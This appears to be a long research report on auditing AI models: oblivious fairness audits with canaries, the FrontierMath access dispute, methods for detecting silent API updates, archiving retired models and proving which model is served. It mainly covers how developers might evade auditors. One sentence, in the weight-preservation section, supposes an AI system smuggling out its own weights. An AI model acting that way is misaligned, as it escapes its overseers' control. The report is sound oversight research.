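
The auditor can learn a canary's true answer beforehand, for example by asking the same question through the developer's public product. If the developer alters *m* of *n* answers, it alters the answer to a particular canary with probability *m*/*n*, provided that it can't tell the canary from other questions. Let *q* be the probability that a canary escapes recognition. With *k* canaries, the auditor's chance of catching the developer is

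1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*.

In the oblivious audit, the size of the candidate set, *N*, replaces *n*.

The developer now has to choose which answers to alter without knowing which ones the auditor will retrieve. To be confident of passing, it must bring the gap in the whole candidate set well below the tolerance ε, in case the auditor happens to draw an unfavourable sample. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with probability 1 − δ by altering

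(|*d*| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/*n*ₘᵢₙ)) × *N*ₘᵢₙ

answers, rounded up. Here *d* is the real gap in the candidate set, and *n*ₘᵢₙ and *N*ₘᵢₙ are the sizes of the smaller group in the audit set and the candidate set.

Suppose the auditor hides 400 questions among 2,000, half of them about each group, and the developer's gap is 0.01 above the tolerance. If the developer wants a 95% chance of passing, the square root is √(2 ln(80)/200), or about 0.21, and it alters 220 answers. In an ordinary audit of the same 400 questions, it would alter 2. With five canaries and *q* = 0.8, the auditor catches the developer 37% of the time in the oblivious audit and 2% of the time in the ordinary one.

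### How much protection the oblivious audit gives

Making 220 changes is certain to be enough, but the developer may need far fewer. A developer who accepts roughly even odds only has to bring the candidate gap down to the tolerance, which takes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 changes. That is 0.5% of the 2,000 answers, the same share as 2 out of 400, so the auditor's chance of catching the developer is again 2%.

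Even a 95% chance of passing takes fewer than 220 changes. If the lender approves about half of each group and the auditor draws 200 people from each, the gap in the audit set typically differs from the gap in the candidate set by about 0.045. A standard normal approximation then gives an estimate of about 84 changes needed.

| Audit and developer's aim | Answers altered | Share altered | Chance of detection |
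|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, certain to pass | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Oblivious, 95% chance by the paper's bound | 220 of 2,000 | 11% | 37% |
| Oblivious, 95% chance by normal approximation | 84 of 2,000 | 4.2% | 16% |
| Oblivious, roughly even odds | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 2% |

By the same approximation, a developer that changed nothing would pass about 41% of the time, because 400 questions are too few to measure an excess of 0.01. The example also works only if the tolerance is above about 0.21, since the gap can't fall below zero. With a stricter tolerance of 0.05, an honest lender with no gap would fail about a quarter of the time. A larger audit set would be fairer to honest lenders, but it would also reduce the safety margin that a dishonest lender needs, which is where the extra detection comes from.

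Godinot and colleagues also applied their formulas for the oblivious audit to the credit-card, defendant and Twitter data. The simulated developer again aimed to hide half of its gap, now with an 80% chance of passing. Each candidate set was twice the size of the audit set. The table shows four of the seven settings, each with 50 canaries.

| Data | Groups compared by | Altered, ordinary | Altered, oblivious | Detection, ordinary | Detection, oblivious |
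|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants (COMPAS) | Race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Criminal defendants (COMPAS) | Gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit-card customers | Gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Posts on Twitter (HateDay) | Language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection is weakest for small groups and small gaps. In the Twitter data, where the smaller group makes up 8% of the posts, an auditor with 50 canaries still almost never catches the developer. With five canaries, the detection rate is at most 21% in any setting.

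The improvement in the other rows also depends on the developer being cautious. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that their formula would require a gap below zero in some settings, where they assumed that the developer removed the whole gap. Judging by their published numbers, this happened in all seven settings. The simulated developer therefore removed half of its gap in the ordinary audit and all of it in the oblivious one. This doubled the share of answers it altered, which largely explains why detection rose. A developer that accepted even odds would again be no easier to catch than in an ordinary audit.

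More canaries would help, but the auditor would need about 750 for a 95% chance of catching a developer that alters 0.5% of its answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) suggests that access to the model's internal calculations could also help. In the paper's simulations, this access did the most to expose manipulated answers, while extra questions and computing power did the most to improve estimates of a fairness gap.

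Canaries are also less reliable with a chatbot than with a yes/no classifier. A chatbot's answers vary from run to run, so one mismatch doesn't prove that the developer altered anything. Canaries taken from the public product, like Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' cross-check, fail if the developer recognises the auditor there too.

The oblivious audit still has two advantages over an ordinary one. The developer must commit to its answers before the auditor chooses the sample, and it must take some risk of failing. The auditor could increase that risk by also hiding which groups it will compare. A developer that equalised its answers for men and women might then fail a comparison by age.

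### Privacy for both sides

Auditors want to hide their questions, and developers want to protect their models from copying. The oblivious audit tries to satisfy both. The developer answers 2,000 questions, but the auditor receives no more answers than in an ordinary audit of 400 questions. Godinot and colleagues write that the auditor learns nothing about the other answers. However, their definition of private information retrieval covers only the auditor's privacy, so a cautious developer would want separate proof that the scheme used also protects those answers.

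The auditor's privacy is also limited, because the developer sees all 2,000 candidate questions and can still hide a gap by preparing special answers to every one. If the candidate questions don't resemble those real customers ask, even a pass earned without special answers is weak evidence about the product.

The developer could instead run its model on encrypted questions, which would remove the need for a candidate set. Godinot and colleagues consider this too restrictive for now. Every layer of the model would have to compute on encrypted numbers, which is slow and often requires changes to the model. Retrieval needs only one encrypted computation per question.

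### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

None of these methods helps if the developer owns the test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI had paid for the problems, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know that the money came from an AI company.

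Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has access to all of them and to the solutions for all but a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI can test any model and publish the results, but can't share the questions without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement, but didn't explain until later that OpenAI had access to the problems. In an online discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

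In April 2025 Epoch AI published the results of its own test of o3, which scored lower than OpenAI had reported. The gap isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, since a model that had memorised the solutions would have done well in Epoch AI's test too. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems.

A better check is to compare scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with scores on the held-out ones. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems.

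| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI holds them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If the models had learned the solutions, they should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. On Tier 4 they did worse on those problems. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on them, but the margin of error is about 15 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a small disadvantage to an advantage of about 25 points. The held-out problems may also be easier or harder than the rest, which Epoch AI could check by comparing other developers' models on the same two groups.

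Unlike a verbal promise, the held-out set makes it possible to look for misuse. But it is too small to detect a modest advantage, and it can't remove the conflict of interest. Payment alone seems less serious than access to the answers. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4, and Epoch AI published a score of 2% on Tier 4.

Secrecy also lets mistakes in the questions go uncorrected. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. At that error rate, a random sample of ten problems would have included at least one faulty problem more than 99% of the time. A procedure like Karamuk and colleagues' could therefore have exposed the errors earlier if reviewers had recognised them.

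Some tests don't need secrecy. Epoch AI now also tests models on mathematics problems from a public list named after Paul Erdős. Nobody had solved these problems when Epoch AI chose them, so no solutions could leak, and a computer can check a proof written in the language Lean. Once someone publishes a solution, though, models trained later may learn it. As of 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, all after the training data cutoff of every model tested so far.

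## Detecting that a model has changed without notice

Outsiders need to know whether a system has changed to judge whether a month-old audit result still holds, but the model's name may not show this. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that affects users and that the developer doesn't disclose. They examined the APIs of nine developers. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten releases in nineteen months. Developers can also change a filter or system prompt without changing any name.

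OpenAI's older API returns a code with each answer that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each, between March and May 2026. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, even though four of the six names had fixed dates. The codes may partly reflect which servers handled a request, so a new code doesn't show that the model behaves differently. Auditors who treated every new code as a change would raise alarms constantly, so outsiders have to look for changes in the output itself.

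### Repeating the same questions

The simplest method is to ask the same questions on two dates and compare the scores. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4 classified numbers as prime or composite with 84% accuracy in March 2023 and 51% in June. Accuracy fell partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked, so the drop doesn't measure mathematical ability alone.

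Repeating tests frequently can also catch temporary changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same political questions to chatbots twice a day. On several days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its judgments changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 was noticeably more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Mistral's answers shifted in the middle of the month, when its chat interface changed, and stayed different. An auditor who tested once a month could easily have missed both Claude changes or mistaken them for normal behaviour.

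Small samples can also miss large changes. Suppose the loan chatbot leaves out an important fee in 12% of its answers, and the auditor wants to know whether a patch has cut this to 6%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The number of answers needed on each date is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

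where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The square is 7.84, the bracket is 0.162 and the squared difference is 0.0036, so the auditor needs about 353 answers per date. With only 100, the chance of detecting the change would be about 32%. Detecting a fall from 12% to 9% would take about 1,630 answers per date. The answers should also cover many different questions, because 353 answers to ten questions reveal little about the rest.

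The 5% limit applies to a single comparison. An auditor who ran a fresh test every day would expect about 18 false alarms a year from a system that never changed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) avoids this with a series of bets. The auditor scores the old and new systems' answers to each prompt, for example for toxicity. Each bet is on how the two scores will differ, and is set by a small neural network trained on the earlier prompts. The auditor starts with a total of 1, which grows or shrinks with each bet. If the systems behave alike, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can check it after every prompt and report a change as soon as it reaches 20. The auditor can also reduce each payout slightly so that small changes don't trigger an alarm. The method needs the old system's answers, which the auditor must have saved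 if that system is no longer available.

### Comparing samples of answers

A score covers only the behaviour that the auditor chose to measure. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test for any difference between two systems' answers. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from both systems, and counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The statistic is

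*D* = (average matches within sample 1) + (average matches within sample 2) − 2 × (average matches between the samples).

If two answers from the old system match at 20 positions on average, two from the new system match at 22, and one from each match at 17, then *D* is 20 + 22 − (2 × 17) = 8. If the systems are identical, *D* should be close to zero. To test whether a value of 8 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and counts how often *D* is at least 8.

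Gao and colleagues tried this test on open models that they had watermarked or quantised (stored at lower precision to save money). With 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. For one model, the answers from Perplexity's version differed from those of Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. No audit cost more than $1 per set of prompts. The study compared companies' versions with the original, but an auditor can use the same test to compare a system's current answers with its own saved ones.

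The method also works on closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave detectably different answers from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't prove that a reseller is serving the real model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

Sending each prompt ten times looks unusual, which could help a developer recognise the auditor. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the API, but the auditor must have a copy of the genuine model. For each of 100 prompts, the copy writes 100 answers. The auditor scores every answer, including the API's, by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens its words tend to come. The API's answer then gets a percentile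 among the copy's answers. If the models are the same, the 100 percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the percentiles *r*₁ to *r*ₙ in ascending order, the test measures unevenness by

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]².

In simulations, the rank-based test was usually better than model equality testing at detecting quantisation, fine-tuning and hidden system prompts. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models. On commercial services, the rank-based test found a difference in more than 96% of trials for Llama models served by Nebius and Novita. The rank-based test can't check a closed model, because outsiders don't have the weights.

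### Tracking token probabilities

Token probabilities reveal much smaller changes than text does. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the prompt "x", request one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the API returns. They average these for each token before and after a possible change. The statistic is the average absolute difference,

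*S* = (1/*k*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token *i*, and *k* is the number of tokens. Shuffling the requests between the two periods again shows how large *S* would be by chance.

They compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The detection score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

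| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if *S* was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected models with public weights, one involved xAI's Grok 4, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

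The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The count of 37 is therefore an estimate, which the companies have not confirmed. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned token probabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models and all of Anthropic's models return none.

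### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the model's output text. A border input is a prompt for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but on a border input, rounding and small hardware variations can change which of the two it chooses.

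A slight change to the model can break a tie between the two top-scoring tokens. If their scores differ by Δ, the odds between them at temperature τ are *e*^(Δ/τ) to 1. If an update moves Δ from 0 to 0.05, the likelier token's probability rises from 50% to only 51% at temperature 1, but to over 99% at temperature 0.01. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become easier to detect on tied prompts and harder on all others.

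The method has three steps:

1. The auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keeps those that produce more than one first token.
2. The auditor sends five of these prompts 50 times each, to record how often each token appears.
3. At each later check, the auditor sends the five prompts three times each and compares the shares.

Chauvin and colleagues compare the two samples by averaging the difference in token shares over the five prompts. The simplest rule, raising an alarm if a token from the first sample is missing from the second, would cause many false alarms when samples are small. With two equally likely tokens, three requests all return the same one 25% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ten requests. On altered open models, the averaging method gave a detection score of 0.9 for $2.20 a year of hourly checks, while the best version of model equality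 testing reached 0.88 for $67.

Researchers used the change-detection method B3IT to check 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days, counting only changes that lasted at least four days. Eight endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Customers who hadn't read the changelog would have seen only the old model name. Chauvin writes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the monitoring continues and that a website with live results is in progress.

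B3IT needs a border input, and in a separate survey of 131 endpoints, the researchers could find none for 22%. The method also needs a very low temperature and a visible first word. Customers can't lower the temperature on Claude Opus 4.7, and they can't see the first word produced by models that always reason out of sight. For many of the newest closed models, auditors therefore have to go back to repeating questions or comparing whole answers, which cost more and miss smaller changes.

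### False alarms and missed changes

A model can give different answers on two days without having changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in two checks by Chen and colleagues, the same version gave different answers to repeated questions in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Auditors can measure this variation by comparing two batches of answers from the same day. The paper adds that earlier studies of drift did not state the smallest change they could detect, which makes a finding of "no change" hard to interpret.

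Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all variation in a model's outputs. Different chips, different software and the other requests a server is handling can all slightly alter the calculations. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared commercial services with their own copies of two open models at temperature zero. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly.

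Formatting can cause false alarms too. Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model in every trial, because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

Developers also split traffic between versions, for example to test an update on some customers first. If an auditor's questions happen to reach the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, the system seems to have changed overnight, although the developer served the same mix on both days. Spreading the questions over several accounts and times of day makes this error less likely.

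A change can be hard to detect when it affects only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that when an 8-bit version of a model supplied only 20% of the answers, model equality testing detected it no more often than chance. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. According to Chauvin and colleagues' B3IT paper, the faults went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak.

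### What a detected change does not reveal

Detecting a change doesn't show what changed or why. New weights, an edited system prompt and an update to the serving software can all trigger the same alarm. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), researchers used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to evaluate AI agents and measured how strongly its judgments influenced the agents' preferences. This influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers conclude that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation. The difference is too large to be chance, but a new filter or a fault in the software that processed the answers might also produce zeros. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's system to find out.

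An alarm also does not show that the change matters to users. Token-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which might have no effect on the loan chatbot's advice. A change in the API may not reach the chat product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that OpenAI's models behaved very differently through the API and the chat interface, and that the API results changed greatly between mid-August and early October.

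An auditor can combine the methods by running a lightweight check every hour and repeating the full loan test only after an alarm. If the repeat shows that the gap has closed, the auditor knows roughly when it closed, but still has to work out whether the company repaired the problem or masked it.

### How a developer can escape detection

A developer could easily recognise an account that sends "x" every hour, then return stored probabilities or send that account's requests to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would harm a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Developers can also make monitoring more expensive without singling anyone out. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API, though nothing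 suggests that this was aimed at monitors.

The rank-based test has the advantage of using ordinary-looking prompts, which are harder to recognise as probes. However, Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a developer that knew how it worked. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend varying accounts, locations and timing, and dividing the probes into a public set and a private one that the auditor keeps replacing. If the private results change while the public ones stay the same, the developer may have adapted to the public probes.

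Changes that affect only rare inputs are even harder to find. Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An auditor who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had a 26% chance of triggering it at least once, and the prompt "x" would almost certainly not have triggered it. Questions about AI development would have triggered it much more often. But the safeguard was in place from launch, so a monitor that compared Fable 5 only with its own earlier outputs would have had no change to detect.

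A developer that knows the probes can defeat all of these methods, just as it can defeat an ordinary audit. Ruling this out would require cryptographic proof of which model is running, which outsiders can't produce without the developer's help.

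## Keeping old versions and proving which version is served

An auditor who knows when a system changed still has to find out whether the developer repaired the fault or masked it. Fresh questions help, but the new version's score on them means little without the old version's score for comparison. Someone therefore has to keep the old version in a form the auditor can query.

### Two versions and two sets of questions

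Suppose a chatbot should warn borrowers about penalties for early repayment but omits the warning on 40% of an auditor's 500 published questions. The developer releases a new version that omits it on only 1% of them. The auditor then writes 500 new questions about the same penalties and tests both versions on both sets.

| Questions | Old version fails | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 40% | 1% |
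| Fresh, if the patch masked the fault | 40% | 36% |
| Fresh, if the patch repaired the fault | 40% | 2% |

If the failure rate on the fresh questions falls only to 36%, the patch masks the fault, because only about a tenth of the improvement (4 points out of 39) extends beyond the questions the developer had seen. If it falls to 2%, nearly all of the improvement carries over, and the developer probably repaired the fault. A fall to 12% would suggest a partial repair.

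The margin of error on the 4-point fall is about 6 points, so the new version may be slightly better on fresh questions or no better. But the difference between a 4-point fall and a 39-point fall is far too large to be due to chance.

The auditor can get three of the four figures without an archive, from the original audit and the version now on sale. The fourth, the old version's score on the fresh questions, requires running the old version. Without that score, the auditor can't tell whether a 36% failure rate on the fresh questions is an improvement. If those questions were harder and the old version would have failed 90% of them, 36% would be a large improvement.

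An auditor who plans ahead can partly avoid this problem by writing 1,000 questions, choosing 500 at random to publish and holding back the rest. The old version would then have failed about equally often on both halves. But auditors often think of better questions only after a patch, and then they need the old version.

When only the score on the published questions improves, the fresh questions may differ from them in a way that matters. If the published questions were about car loans and the fresh ones are about mortgages, the developer may have fully fixed the model's advice on car loans. The published questions may also have spread across the web and entered the new version's training data without anyone at the company choosing to include them.

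When both scores improve, the auditor should check the content of the new answers. A chatbot that refuses to discuss loans never gives advice without a warning, so the auditor should count refusals separately. A filter that adds a standard warning to every loan conversation repairs the chatbot but leaves the fault in the model. The fresh questions may also resemble the published ones so closely that one narrow filter catches both.

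A developer that hosts its own archive could also mislead the auditor by making the old version worse, so that the new one looks like a bigger improvement. Running the published questions on the old version again should give about 40%. This check would catch a careless change, but a developer that had stored the old version's answers to those questions could return them and pass.

### What to keep besides the weights

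*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) points out that a version number isn't enough to make research reproducible, because developers can quickly change the filters around a model. For example, the image generators DALL-E and Google Gemini added words to users' prompts to make the people pictured more diverse. An auditor who later ran only the archived weights would get different pictures from the ones users saw.

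A retest of the deployed system needs all of the following.

| What to keep | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The old version lacks instructions that shaped its answers |
| Filters, with their rules and thresholds | It answers questions that it used to block |
| Routing rules, and every model they could choose | A different model answers |
| Tools, with saved copies of what they returned | A web search finds pages that did not exist at the time |
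| Settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | The auditor mistakes a change of setting for a change of model |
| Dated change log | The auditor combines parts that were never in use together |

A change log would have settled much of the dispute over the 2020 Facebook experiment. Outsiders still don't know when most of Meta's 63 emergency changes took effect. Anthropic publishes something close to a change log for one part of its system, the system prompts of its chat products. According to Willison, it is the only major AI lab to publish these prompts, and its archive goes back to July 2024. Willison split the archive into a file for each model and used the files to list what had changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

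### What happens when a developer retires a model

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting Codex, its model for writing computer code. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, which was probably an undercount. OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, but a researcher who got a different result with GPT-3.5 couldn't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differed. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for temporary access to Codex but didn't make clear who would qualify. At the time, it kept dated snapshots of its newer models for only three months.

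Anthropic has since promised, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that it uses heavily inside the company from then on. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything at other AI labs.

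However, the promise is to store the models, not to let outsiders use them. Anthropic said only that it was exploring whether to keep some models available after retirement. It has kept Claude Opus 3 available since retiring it on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users can still chat with the model, and researchers can request it through the API. Anthropic intends to grant these requests liberally but does not commit to similar access for other models. An auditor could therefore run the two-version retest on Opus 3, though Anthropic would know who was asking.

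Anthropic explains that the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number. Storage is much cheaper. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running it for customers can take eight data-centre chips. An audit may need the old version to run for only a few hours, so a developer could reload it for a day when an auditor asks, without continuing to offer it to customers.

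There are four main ways to keep an old version, and they differ in who controls it.

| Arrangement | Cost | Security | Who may run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot on the API | High, because the developer keeps chips ready for it | Same as for any model on sale | Any customer, until the developer retires it |
| Storage by the developer | Low | No extra copies outside the company, but the developer could alter or delete it | The developer, and anyone it admits |
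| Escrow with a third party | Storage and guarding, plus chips for each test | Another copy that thieves could steal | Whoever the escrow agreement names |
| Storage by a regulator | Similar to escrow, at public expense | Copies from several companies in one place, an attractive target | The regulator and assessors it appoints |

Escrow is better for the retest than hosting by the developer because, if the escrow agent runs the old version on its own computers, the developer can't alter it or see the fresh questions. But the developer has to trust someone else with what may be its most valuable property. To reduce that risk, the agent could hold an encrypted copy while the developer holds the key, so that a thief would have to steal both. The developer could then block an audit by withholding the key, unless the agreement also placed a copy of the key with a regulator or another trusted party.

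Keeping a model also carries a risk that encryption doesn't remove. *On model weight preservation* considers a model that turns out to be dangerously good at something like designing biological weapons. It argues that Anthropic should then break its promise and delete the weights, because outsiders might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out. But deletion would destroy the best evidence of how the model became dangerous, so a developer and its auditors could agree in advance on who would have to approve it.

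### Proving that the audited model is the one customers get

Even a perfect archive doesn't show which model customers are using today. A developer can start to prove this by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that works like the hash of an auditor's questions. But the commitment alone doesn't show which model wrote a particular answer. For that, the developer has to attach a proof to the answer, as follows:

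1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. The auditor reveals the test questions. The developer returns each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
3. The auditor checks the proofs and publishes the audit result next to the commitment.
4. Later, a customer or regulator asks for a proof of an ordinary answer and checks it against the same commitment.

The protocol in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) also puts the commitment before the questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* tested the reverse order. The simulated developer chose its training data to fit the audit, and its model scored over 99% on the audit but under 30% on new examples of the same kind. Every proof was valid because the committed model had given those answers. Six of the nine published schemes the paper reviewed were at least partly vulnerable to this attack.

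Commitments would also make an archive more trustworthy. If a developer commits to each version on its release date, an auditor who queries an old version years later can ask for proof that the answers come from the committed weights. A developer that had degraded the weights in the meantime couldn't provide that proof.

### How a computer can check an answer without the weights

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. There is a quick way to check such a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose the developer reports that *C* = *AB*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. The checker picks a list of random numbers *r*, and tests whether

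*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This takes about 3*n*² multiplications instead of *n*³, or roughly 1,400 times fewer when *n* is 4,096. If the arithmetic uses whole numbers up to a prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. For the prime used in one recent system, that probability is less than one in two billion.

In this simple test, the checker has to see the matrices. Modern proof systems apply related random tests to encoded versions of all the model's calculations, so the checker needs only the commitment. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights beyond the fact that the claim is true.

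These proofs require exact arithmetic, but models normally run with rounded decimals, and their results can vary slightly from run to run. Developers of proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) found that one converted model's most likely next token matched the original's in 86.3% of positions. Two other converted models scored within 1.7 points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Those differences are small for most users but large enough to affect an audit. Unless the developer also serves the converted model to customers, the proof applies to a slightly different model from the one they use.

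### What the proofs cost

Proving a reply has become much faster. An earlier system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026, *Hollow-LLM Attack*). On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, built with researchers at several universities and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

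The main measurements for FlashProve come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The table compares them with Solberg's figures for Sable.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Computing time compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
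| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads aren't directly comparable, because each team measured its overhead against its own way of running the model. Sable is also suitable only for models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

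FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second includes the tokens in the prompt, and FlashProve reaches it only by handling many requests together. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a method that needs less computation and has the customer's computer do the checking, notes that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt. Solberg notes that by default each proof checks only the next token. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. It doesn't check the random choice between likely tokens, and a reply that the developer has cut short still passes. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped.

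This much computing is manageable for an audit. If each of the loan auditor's 1,000 prompts came to 1,024 tokens with its reply, one chip could prove them all in about 2.6 hours at FlashProve's batch speed. Proving every customer's reply would take far too much computing, but a random sample might be enough. Gong and colleagues explain that a developer can answer first and produce the proof later, when somebody selects that reply for checking. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the developer's computing costs.

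If a developer used a different model for 1% of requests, proofs for 300 randomly chosen requests would have a 95% chance of exposing it. If it did so for 0.03%, the expected share for Fable 5's hidden safeguard, the same chance would require about 10,000 proofs. The requests must be chosen after the developer has sent and recorded its replies. Otherwise the developer could use the committed model only for the requests it knew it would have to prove.

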